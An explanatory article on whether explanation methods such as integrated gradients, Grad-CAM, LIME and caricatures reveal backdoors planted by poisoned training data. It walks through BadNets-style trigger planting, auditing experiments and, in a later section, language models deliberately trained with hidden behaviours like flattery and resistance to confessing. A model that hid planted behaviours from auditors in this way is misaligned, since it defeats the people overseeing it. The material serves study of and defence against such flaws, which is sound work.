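# Model explanations and backdoor triggers: what explanations reveal and what they miss

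## What are backdoors and model explanations, and how could one reveal the other?

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of an image or a phrase in a prompt. Without it, the model behaves much like a normally trained one, so someone who tests it on ordinary data finds nothing wrong.

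An explanation is the output, usually an image or a set of scores, of a method that describes how a model processes an input. Researchers built such methods to find out which parts of a photograph lead a model to its label, and to debug models whose accuracy looks fine. If a trigger changes how a network processes an image, an explanation might expose the change. How well this works depends on the method and on what the auditor wants to find out.

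### Image classifiers and their scores

Much of the research uses image classifiers. The running example here is one that labels any photograph with a yellow square in its bottom right corner as a tench, a freshwater fish. It comes from *What Do You See?* by Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), who built such models to test explanations.

To a classifier, a photograph is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers before it and applies a simple function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits S into probabilities:

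P(class) = exp(S of that class) / sum of exp(S) over all classes

Suppose a model has only three classes, and a photograph of a harvester in a field yields logits of 4 for "harvester", 2 for "hay" and 1 for "tench". The probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the label is "harvester". Many explanation methods work from the logit. A class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' logits fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, so using the logit keeps the explanation focused on the class in question.

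### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a private set of images. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor and still pass that check by poisoning the training data. The trainer stamps the trigger, a yellow square, on a fraction of the training images, labels them as a chosen target class, and then trains the network in the usual way. The trainer doesn't need to program a response to the square, because training searches for weights that fit both the true and the false labels, and those weights have to respond to the square.

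Lin and colleagues write the stamping step as

x′ = (1 − M)x + MΔ

where x is the original image, Δ is the trigger pattern, and M is a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Take a pixel of the harvester photograph with the colour (90, 140, 60), a dull green, and let Δ be pure yellow, (255, 255, 0). If the pixel lies inside the square, M is 1, so the new colour is 0 · (90, 140, 60) + 1 · (255, 255, 0), which is yellow. If it lies outside, M is 0 and the pixel keeps its dull green. A mask value of 0.5 would blend the two and give a fainter square.

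The attack barely reduces accuracy on clean inputs. In one test, Gu and colleagues trained a network to label a handwritten digit as the next digit up whenever a trigger appeared in the corner. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, and it gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger. In another test, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made a traffic-sign detector classify about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A validation set of clean images cannot expose the backdoor because it never contains the trigger.

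*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) distinguishes triggers confined to a small patch from triggers that slightly alter the whole image. It also describes "clean label" poisoning, in which the attacker tampers only with images that already belong to the target class, so every label is still correct. A yellow square is about the easiest trigger for a person to see, and results with it may not carry over to a faint distortion of the whole image.

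Some evidence suggests that a backdoor leaves a mark inside the network. Gu and colleagues compared average activations on clean images of traffic signs and on images of traffic signs stamped with the trigger. They found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so its activations keep a rough map of where things are. But they found those neurons by feeding in stamped images, which an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot do.

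### Heatmaps from gradients

A feature attribution is an explanation that scores each part of the input by its importance to the prediction, and for images the scores can be drawn as a heatmap. In the simplest method, Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels, meaning how fast the logit would change if a given colour value changed slightly, and use the size of that number as the pixel's score. A colour image has three such values at each pixel, and they keep the largest. Near a given photograph, the network behaves roughly like a linear formula whose weights are given by the gradient, and the size of a pixel's weight measures its influence. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network, from the logit to the pixels.

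The gradient measures only the effect of a small change, so it can miss an input that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input and the output f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x grows from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire rise. The same could happen with a trigger. If the tench logit levels off once the square reaches half its actual brightness, a slight change to the square's colour has no effect on the logit, and the plain gradient assigns the square no importance.

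Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the rule for the backward pass. Ordinarily the signal travels back through a ReLU only where the neuron was active. The guided version also sets the signal to zero wherever it is negative. So if an active neuron receives a backward signal of −0.5, the ordinary gradient passes on −0.5, and guided backpropagation passes on 0. This removes the influence of neurons that lower the score and makes the resulting pictures much sharper, but they are no longer true gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) observed in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph with both animals. On a stamped photograph, it might highlight both the harvester and the square, whichever label one asks about.

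Integrated gradients deal with the flat spot by adding up gradients along a route. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a neutral baseline image b, usually all black, and move in a straight line from it to the actual image x. The score for input value i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output for the class and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the one-input example, with b = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5 and the score is 2 · 0.5 = 1, which is exactly the rise in the output. This holds in general, since the scores always add up to F(x) − F(b). If the network gives "tench" a probability near zero for a black image and 0.99 for the stamped photograph, the scores sum to about 0.99, and a useful map would place most of that on the square.

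The formula also gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, because the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) is zero. A black square would therefore receive no score against a black baseline, even if it determined the model's prediction. The 2017 paper presented integrated gradients as uniquely justified by its axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and offers other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. All of these axioms govern how a method divides credit among pixels, but they don't guarantee that the map will expose a backdoor.

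Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It starts from the last convolutional layer, where Selvaraju and colleagues expected the best compromise between meaning and position. That layer consists of many feature maps, each a small grid of activations Aᵏ that shows where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of each map, and this gives the map a weight:

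αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ over cells (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose one feature map responds to yellow patches, with a weight of 0.8 for "tench" and an activation of 5 in the corner cell. A second responds to wheels, with a weight of −0.5 and an activation of 4 in the centre. The corner then scores 4, and the centre scores −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Gu and colleagues found neurons devoted to the trigger in this same layer, which makes it a promising place to look, but the method's resolution is low. In two of the standard networks of the time, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A small trigger may occupy only part of a cell.

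Guided Grad-CAM combines the two previous methods by enlarging the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product keeps fine detail inside the regions that matter for the class. It also inherits the failures of both methods, since a pixel that is zero in either map is zero in the product.

### Heatmaps from altered copies

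Some methods, such as occlusion, use only the network's inputs and outputs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the label changed to "tennis ball". On the stamped harvester, a successful test would cover the yellow patch, sharply reduce the tench probability and restore the label "harvester". The result depends on the square's size and step length, because a square that covers half of the trigger may leave the backdoor working.

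LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), alters many regions at once. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) breaks the image version into three steps. First, an algorithm divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Second, LIME makes many copies of the photograph in which it greys out a random selection of superpixels, and runs each copy through the classifier. Third, it fits a simple linear model g that predicts the classifier's output f from the list of superpixels left visible. The fit minimises

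Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(s))²

over all copies z, where s is a list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels remain, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of superpixels that may carry a weight, so that a person can read the answer. If the tench probability is 0.99 whenever the yellow square is visible and 0.01 whenever it is not, the square's superpixel gets a weight of about 0.98 and the others get roughly nothing.

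The paper notes that its method cannot explain a model that classifies any sepia-toned picture as "retro", because no single superpixel carries the tone. A trigger spread over the whole image would pose the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues raised another objection to experiments that alter pixels, which applies to both occlusion and LIME. A photograph with grey holes looks like nothing in the training data, so a score may fall for that reason alone.

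### Caricatures

A caricature gives no score to any pixel. It belongs to feature visualisation, which *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes as creating an idealised image for a given set of activations. The method runs a photograph x through the network, records the activations a(x) at one chosen layer, and then searches for a new image u that excites the layer in the same direction:

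caricature(x) = the image u that maximises ⟨a(u), a(x)⟩

The brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching activations and adds up the results. If a(x) is (3, 0, 1), a candidate with activations (6, 0, 2) scores 18 + 0 + 2 = 20, and one with (0, 5, 0) scores 0. The search therefore exaggerates whatever the layer registered in the photograph and drops the rest. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) compares caricatures with four kinds of heatmap. Each caricature was made with 512 steps of optimisation, under constraints that keep the image from turning into noise. For the yellow-square classifier, one might hope that the caricature of a stamped photograph would show yellow patches or fish scales where the caricature from a network without the backdoor shows only wheels and straw.

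### Four tasks for an auditor

"Revealing a backdoor" can mean several things, and what an auditor needs to start with depends on which one is meant. Some require reference models, which are normally trained models that the auditor compares with the suspect one.

| Task | What the auditor has | Success on the yellow-square classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model detection | The suspect model, reference models and ordinary photographs | The auditor concludes that the classifier is abnormal |
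| Input flagging | The suspect model, reference models and a mixture of clean and stamped photographs | The stamped photographs stand out from the clean ones |
| Trigger highlighting | A stamped photograph | The heatmap is bright on the yellow square and dark elsewhere |
| Trigger recovery | The suspect model, but no stamped photograph | The auditor arrives at a yellow square and confirms that stamping it on new photographs yields "tench" |

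For model detection and input flagging, Denain and Steinhardt use an anomaly score, which measures how far a model's explanation is from the reference models' explanations, relative to how much those explanations vary among themselves. They call input flagging "localization", which is confusing because the task is to pick out whole images, rather than regions within them. Trigger highlighting does search within an image, and its heatmap can be checked against the mask M in the stamping formula, which specifies exactly which pixels should be marked.

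An explanation method can succeed at one task and be useless for another. A heatmap that covers the yellow square perfectly helps only an auditor who already has a stamped photograph, and therefore most of the secret. Another method may flag a stamped photograph because its explanation differs greatly from the reference models' explanations, even though the explanation highlights the hay instead of the square. Trigger recovery is the task closest to the situation of the customer in *BadNets*, who has a working network and a set of clean images but doesn't know what to look for.

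### Measuring input flagging with AUROC

Input flagging gives each image a score. Researchers usually use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to summarize in one number how well the scores separate abnormal images from normal ones. The curve plots the share of abnormal images that an auditor catches against the share of normal images flagged by mistake, as the flagging threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

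Suppose three clean photographs have anomaly scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, and three stamped ones have 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6. The stamped photograph with 1.1 scores higher than two of the clean ones, and the other two stamped photographs score higher than all three. The stamped photograph therefore scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one stamped and one clean photograph, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89. Perfect separation would give 1, and scores unrelated to the trigger would give about 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that stamped photographs tend to look more normal than clean ones.

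The AUROC is imprecise when samples are small. Denain and Steinhardt compare 40 normal images with 40 abnormal ones, and at that size they treat any value between 0.4 and 0.6 as indistinguishable from chance. The AUROC also does not reflect how rare triggers are in practice. Suppose one photograph in a thousand contains the yellow square, and a threshold catches all of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean photographs. The AUROC is then at least 0.99, but the auditor still gets about ten false alarms for every correctly flagged photograph.

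## Which abnormal models do explanations detect?

An auditor who has a trained network but no image containing the trigger can still check whether the network resembles others of its kind. Denain and Steinhardt call a model abnormal if it differs from a set of normal models, and they test whether an explanation method gives abnormal and normal models different explanations. The experimenters know which models they tampered with, so they can evaluate a method without deciding what a correct explanation looks like. The results below come from the corrected version of May 2023.

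### Twelve normal models and twenty-four abnormal ones

The reference models are twelve ResNet-50s, 50-layer convolutional networks that were a standard choice for image research at the time. They were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. Different seeds lead to different weights and somewhat different explanations, even when the networks classify photographs about equally well. The twelve models therefore show how much explanations vary among normal models.

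The 24 abnormal models fall into seven families. Six have backdoors, four rely on a spurious cue, and the other fourteen belong to the remaining five families.

| Family | What is unusual about the model | Kind of anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | It learned from photographs with random noise added | Stark |
| Adversarial training | It learned from photographs altered to cause mistakes | Stark |
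| Shape bias | It relies on outlines more than on surface texture | Stark |
| Backdoor | It responds to a planted trigger | Subtle |
| Spurious cue | It uses a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object | Subtle |
| Blurred faces | It learned from photographs in which people's faces were blurred | Subtle |
| Missing class | Its training data left out part of ImageNet's range of classes | Subtle |

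Stark anomalies lower a model's accuracy on ordinary test images. Subtle ones change its behaviour only on a few inputs or on unusual ones, so an auditor is unlikely to notice them from a standard accuracy test.

For model detection, Denain and Steinhardt applied five explanation methods to 36 models on 50 random ImageNet photographs, producing 9,000 explanations. The methods were caricatures and four kinds of heatmap, including integrated gradients. Because the photographs don't contain the trigger, a backdoored model can stand out only if the backdoor has also changed how it processes ordinary images.

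### How the anomaly score works

Comparing 9,000 pictures by eye would be slow and hard to repeat, so the audit measures the distance between two explanations with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes both pictures through a separate, already trained network and compares the activations they produce. For pictures u and v, the distance is

d(u, v) = Σ over layers l of the average over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (ûₗ − v̂ₗ)‖²

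where ûₗ and v̂ₗ are the two sets of activations at layer l, scaled to unit length at each position, and wₗ is a list of weights that the designers of LPIPS fitted to human judgements of similarity. The symbol ⊙ means that matching entries are multiplied. Identical pictures have distance 0. A plain comparison of pixels would report a large difference between two caricatures with the same wheel in slightly different places, and LPIPS is more forgiving of such shifts.

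A raw distance doesn't tell the auditor much, because some photographs produce explanations that vary a lot from one normal model to the next. The anomaly score corrects for this. If E(f, x) is the explanation of model f on photograph x, and f₁ to f₁₂ are the reference models, then

score(f, x) = [mean over i of d(E(f, x), E(fᵢ, x))] / [mean over pairs i ≠ j of d(E(fᵢ, x), E(fⱼ, x))]

Suppose there are only three reference models, A, B and C. On the harvester photograph, the explanations of A and B are 0.4 apart, those of A and C 0.5, and those of B and C 0.6. The average of these distances, 0.5, is the denominator of the score. A suspect model's explanation is 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 away from the three, an average of 0.75. Its score is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, so its explanation is one and a half times as far from those of the reference models as they are from one another on average.

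Reference model A is on average 0.45 from the other two, B is 0.50 and C is 0.55, which gives them scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Denain and Steinhardt average each model's scores over the 50 photographs and count a suspect as detected if its mean is higher than that of every reference model. If the harvester were typical of the 50 photographs, the suspect's mean would be about 1.5 and C's about 1.1, so the suspect would count as detected.

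Averaging can hide an anomaly that shows up on only a few photographs. If a suspect model's explanations look entirely normal on 49 photographs, scoring 1.0 each, and very strange on the fiftieth, scoring 3.0, the mean is 52/50 = 1.04. That is below C's 1.1, so the model would pass under the rule. An auditor who looked at the fiftieth explanation might well have flagged the model from that alone.

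### How often the rule accuses a normal model

If a newly trained, normal ResNet-50 has a score exchangeable with those of the twelve reference models, meaning that all orderings of the thirteen scores are equally likely, it has a 1 in 13 chance of scoring highest. The audit's rule would then flag a normal model about 7.7% of the time.

The real rate may be higher because the printed formula does not exclude a reference model's distance to itself, which is zero. The numerator averages a model's distance to all twelve reference models. If the calculation included the zero, every reference model's score would shrink to 11/12 of its proper value, while the suspect's score would stay the same. A typical thirteenth model, with a score of 1.0, would then avoid being flagged only if some reference model had a proper score of at least 12/11, or about 1.09.

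Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) use a similar score in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, and their formula excludes a model's distance to itself. Recalculating the scores would show whether the earlier audit did the same, since Denain and Steinhardt released the model weights, the explanations and the anomaly score for every method, image and model. If the audit included these zero distances, multiplying the reference scores by 12/11 removes their effect.

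The audit missed some of the abnormal families with every method, which suggests that its threshold was not far too lax. A threshold that flagged most normal models would also flag most nearly normal ones.

### What the five methods caught

The audit always detected the models with randomised smoothing and those with a shape bias. Denain and Steinhardt also list adversarial training among the stark anomalies that existing methods can detect.

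On the subtle anomalies, the outcome depended on the pairing of method and flaw:

| | Caricatures | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Spurious-cue models | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Blurred-face models | none | none |
| Missing-class models | none | none |

None of the other three methods detected a blurred-face or missing-class model either. The explanations of these models stayed within the range seen in the reference models.

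With so few models in each family, some detections could occur by chance. If six more normal models replaced the backdoored ones in the audit, and their scores were exchangeable with those of the twelve reference models, one of the six would have the highest of the eighteen scores a third of the time, giving at least one detection. With four models instead of six, there would be at least one detection a quarter of the time. Integrated gradients caught only one backdoored model, and caricatures caught only one spurious-cue model, so these results are weak evidence that the methods respond to those flaws at all.

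Luck is a poor explanation for a complete success such as 6 of 6, even allowing for five methods and a threshold that might be somewhat too low. Six new normal models would fill the top six of eighteen places by chance only once in 18,564 tries, and four would fill the top four of sixteen once in 1,820. But such a result shows only that the backdoored models differ from the references. The score doesn't show whether the difference comes from the response to the trigger or from a side effect of how the models learned it.

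The caricature result is a little surprising because *BadNets* reported trigger neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. On a clean photograph, these neurons have activations of zero and contribute nothing to the inner product that a caricature maximises. If the backdoor had changed only those neurons, the caricatures of the 50 ordinary photographs should have looked normal, so the poisoned training must have altered something else about how the layer responds to ordinary images. This helps an auditor who has no stamped photograph, but a caricature that looks odd for this reason may contain no hint of the trigger.

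An auditor doesn't know which flaw to look for, and so can't choose the method that suits it. The auditor could instead run both methods and reject a model if either one flags it. On these models, that would have caught all ten with a backdoor or a spurious cue, but missed every model with blurred faces or a missing class. It would also raise the false-alarm rate. If each method has a rate of 1 in 13, the combined rate could reach 2 in 13 for two methods and 5 in 13 for all five.

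The choice of distance measure also adds uncertainty. LPIPS depends on the network used to compare the pictures, and Denain and Steinhardt also ran the detection test with versions built on two other networks, VGG and SqueezeNet. A suspect model counts as detected if it scores above the highest reference model by any margin, so a model near that threshold can cross it when the measure changes, even if the explanations stay the same. The exact counts within a family therefore apply only to one combination of explanation method and distance measure.

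### Why failures count for more than successes

The explanation methods were best at detecting models with a shape bias or randomised smoothing. Auditors need the methods least for these models, because a standard accuracy test already shows that they score lower on ordinary photographs. Detecting them is a reasonable minimum requirement for an explanation method, but it gives an auditor little information beyond the accuracy figure.

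Denain and Steinhardt argue that they made their test easy, so failures should count for more than passes. The auditor in their experiment has twelve reference models that match a normal version of the suspect model in architecture, kind of training and data. Someone who downloads a network from a stranger would have to train these references first, which requires the original data, the full training procedure and enough computing power to run it twelve times. Any mismatch in the procedure could also change the explanations, which might make a normal model look abnormal. A method that cannot pick out a blurred-face model with twelve well-matched references is unlikely to do better with worse ones.

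In some respects, the test is harder than a real investigation, because it uses random photographs rather than ones chosen to provoke a suspected flaw, and it reduces each explanation to a distance. A person might notice fish scales in the caricature of a harvester where LPIPS measures only a slight difference in texture. A failure therefore shows only that this combination of method, photographs and distance did not reveal the flaw. Different photographs or a different distance might reveal some of the flaws that were missed, but someone relying on the explanations would have to choose them before knowing the flaw.

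These results cover image classifiers and explanation methods that were current in 2022. The tested networks are convolutional, while newer vision systems often use transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The audit might give different results for transformers, depending partly on how much their explanations vary from one normal model to the next.

### When normal models disagree

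An abnormal model stands out only if its explanations differ from those of the reference models by more than the reference models' explanations differ from one another, and recent work suggests that this normal variation can be large. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares attribution maps, produced by methods including integrated gradients and occlusion, across models that are almost equally accurate. For each pair of models that predict the same class for an input, it calculates what fraction of the highest-scoring features, say the top 10%, the two maps share. Models that start from different initial weights tend to share fewer of these features than models that differ only in the shuffling of the training data or in which neurons are randomly switched off during training. Different seeds usually mean different initial weights, so a reference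 set like the one in the audit includes the source of variation that reduces agreement most.

Vision transformers can vary more drastically. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) sorts such models into aligned, inverted and unexplainable regimes according to their explanations. In one configuration, three models trained on the same data distribution with different seeds each fell into a different regime.

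A made-up example shows how this would affect the anomaly score. Suppose all twelve reference models belong to one regime and their explanations are 0.2 apart, while a tampered model's explanations are 0.4 from each of them. Its score is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.0. Now suppose six of the references belong to a second regime, whose explanations are 0.8 from those of the first. The average distance between two references rises to about 0.53. The tampered model is still 0.4 from the six references in its own regime but 0.8 from the other six, so its average distance is 0.6 and its score drops to about 1.14. The tampering has changed its explanations just as much as before, but its margin over a normal model has shrunk from 100% to 14%, and ordinary noise could hide it. An auditor of transformers might do better to compare a suspect model only with references in the same regime, or to use its distance to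 the nearest few references.

### Later audits with reference models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 reuse parts of the design. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares heatmaps across three models to find spurious cues, the flaw that integrated gradients had caught in 4 of 4 cases. The first is the suspect model, which may have learned from biased data. The second is a baseline that learned the same task from data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and the third learned to predict the attribute itself.

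The procedure divides each image into regions, averages the heatmap scores within each region and ranks the regions by importance. Each region's median rank over the whole test set forms the model's profile, and the procedure then calculates the correlations between the profiles of different models. For example, the suspect model might be a classifier meant to identify hair colour from photographs of faces. If hair ranks highest and the jaw near the bottom for the baseline, but the jaw ranks near the top for both the suspect and the model that predicts gender, the suspect is probably using gender as a shortcut.

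On photographs of celebrities, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations were stable across random seeds and changed with how strongly the attribute was tied to the label in the training data. The method can also work when a person cannot see the cue. But the auditor must name the suspected attribute beforehand and have labels for it, whereas Denain and Steinhardt's score requires no guess about the flaw. Ranking regions over a whole dataset also suits images with the same things in the same places, such as aligned faces and brain scans, and is harder to apply to more varied images, such as a mixture of harvesters and fish.

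Berta and colleagues stay closest to the original set-up. They imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a commercial training service, supplies the data, and wants to know whether the provider has added a backdoor. Their backdoors are "semantic", meaning that the attacker adds an unrelated kind of natural picture to one class, so there is no fixed patch to look for. The authority trains its own clean models, which differ only in their random seeds, and scores the delivered model by its median distance from them.

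Their method differs from the 2022 audit in several ways that bear on its results. It compares the models directly instead of comparing their explanations. The authority also trains some poisoned models, and uses both groups to choose the threshold ν that maximises

J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

If a threshold catches 9 of 10 poisoned models and clears 8 of 10 clean ones, J is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A threshold that catches all 10 and clears the same 8 has a J of 0.8 and would be preferred. Denain and Steinhardt's rule uses only the normal models and sets the threshold at their highest score.

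The choice of inputs matters too. Berta and colleagues tried ordinary test images, random noise and several kinds of constructed image. They got the best results from images generated from the suspect model under constraints that push them away from clean samples and towards possible backdoor inputs. Asking the provider to use adversarial training also helped. Denain and Steinhardt's audit counts such training as an anomaly, but it is normal here because the clean reference models undergo it too. With these choices, the method could often separate clean and poisoned models completely using fewer than 30 models, whereas some earlier detectors had needed more than a thousand. This supports the suspicion that 50 random photographs are a weak probe, although this method reaches a verdict by measuring the distance between models and gives the auditor no picture to interpret.

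### Planted flaws in language models

Researchers also test auditing tools on language models in which they have deliberately planted flaws. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questions each model using various tools, then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if one guess describes that behaviour, which is harder than noticing that the model is unusual.

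The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Some had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it, and all were further trained against confessing. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that read or change a model's internal activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. The same tools slightly lowered the success rate on models with the stronger training against confession.

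Some abnormal models are easier to detect than others even when they show their behaviour about equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, among them a preference for Italian food, in two small language models. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it at about the same rate, but large differences in detection remained. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to a correct identification 41.1% of the time for models trained directly on the quirk, and 16.3% of the time for models that learned it from the outputs of those models.

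Results for one way of planting a flaw may therefore not hold for another. The image audit had six backdoored models and four with spurious cues, and a perfect score on either group is weak evidence that explanations would detect backdoors or cues planted in other ways. Flaws that nobody planted differ even more from those tested, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to them.

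Comparison with normal models still matters in this newer work. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results when a tool could compare the altered model with a reference, such as the model it started from. Without a reference, performance was often poor. They note that many of the most advanced models in use have no natural reference.

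## Why do models trained on incomplete data go unnoticed?

Every explanation method in Denain and Steinhardt's audit missed the models trained without one class and the model trained on images with blurred faces. To build each missing-class model, Denain and Steinhardt deleted every image of one class from ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the rest, with the same settings as for the normal models. They did this for backpacks, academic gowns and Welsh springer spaniels. They drew the first two at random from all 1,000 classes and the spaniel from the dog breeds, because ImageNet has so many that they expected the loss of one to be harder to detect. Each model has zero accuracy on its missing class and almost normal accuracy on the others.

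The blurred-face model was trained on all 1,000 classes, and its overall accuracy drops by less than 1%. Its accuracy drops most on harmonicas, probably because players hold the instrument against their mouths, so the blur covers part of it.

### One class in a thousand

A random photograph has a 0.1% chance of belonging to the backpack class, so in about 95% of such audits (0.999⁵⁰), none of the 50 photographs would belong to it and the auditor would see no explanation of a backpack.

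Taking more photographs would not help much. An auditor needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one backpack, and averaging the scores would then hide it. Even if backpacks score 2.0 and everything else scores 1.0, the mean is about 1.001, however large the sample. A larger sample would help only if the auditor looked at the highest scores or averaged the scores separately for each class.

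The gap is also hard to see in overall accuracy, for the same reason. If a normal network labels about 76% of photographs correctly, losing one class lowers accuracy by 0.001 × 0.76, or about 0.0008. Denain and Steinhardt cite a standard deviation of 0.001 between networks that differ only in their random seed, so the drop from a missing class is within the normal variation between seeds. The blurred-face model may be easier to catch this way. If its accuracy fell by half a percentage point, for example, the drop would be five standard deviations, and comparing accuracies would flag a model that all five explanation methods had failed to detect.

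The choice of distance measure doesn't explain the failure. Denain and Steinhardt repeated the test with three versions of LPIPS, four heatmap methods and caricatures at seven layers. Only four of the resulting 132 tests on these four models led to a detection. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 13, normal models would produce about ten false alarms in that many tests. The tests overlap too much for an exact comparison, but the models with incomplete data did not stand out.

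### Showing the model what it never saw

Denain and Steinhardt also ran a test without this dilution. They gave each missing-class model 40 photographs from its missing class and 40 from other classes, and measured how well the anomaly score separated the two groups. For the blurred-face model, the 40 abnormal photographs were harmonica pictures that contained a face. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

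| Method | Spaniel missing | Gown missing | Backpack missing | Faces blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Caricatures, range over seven layers | 0.38–0.66 | 0.32–0.61 | 0.41–0.67 | 0.28–0.82 |

The 33 values for the missing-class models range from 0.32 to 0.81. Only two are above 0.7, the level Denain and Steinhardt treat as acceptable, and about two thirds are between 0.4 and 0.6. Dilution is therefore only part of the problem, because even an auditor who happened to pick 40 backpacks would usually see nothing odd in the explanations.

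This is a little surprising for the heatmaps, because each one explains whichever class the model predicts. For a photograph of a backpack, a normal network's heatmap will usually explain the label "backpack", while the heatmap from a network that never saw a backpack in training has to explain another label, perhaps "purse". The two heatmaps are still nearly the same, presumably because both networks respond to the same bag. The auditor would have learned more from the predicted label printed beside the heatmap than from the heatmap itself.

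### Do the other classes supply the missing features?

Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing a class barely changes what the network learns, because most features are shared between classes. A network trained without one kind of bag can still learn about straps, buckles and canvas from other bags and clothing. Their evidence is that caricatures failed to detect the missing classes, but caricatures might simply be too insensitive to detect them, so the explanation needs independent support.

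If shared features hide a missing class, the missing spaniel class should have been the hardest to detect, because the network still saw many other dogs. Instead, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM gave their best missing-class results on it. The Grad-CAM result hardly changes with the distance measure; it is 0.80 instead of 0.81 with the SqueezeNet version of LPIPS.

If the photographs were independent, chance alone would be unlikely to produce an AUROC of 0.81. With 40 images in each group, the standard error is about 0.065, so 0.81 is nearly five standard errors above 0.5. But 40 photographs of the same breed are not independent. A network might process spaniels slightly unusually because of its seed, which would raise all 40 scores together. Testing normal networks outside the reference set would check for this. If their AUROC on spaniels were also sometimes as high as 0.8, the result would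 not be evidence of missing data.

The exception may also be real. A network has to rely on details such as coat colour to separate a Welsh springer spaniel from its close relatives. A network that never had to make this distinction may base its prediction on other parts of the dog, which would shift the heatmap. One dog model is not enough to test this. A test would need several missing breeds, with several seeds for each.

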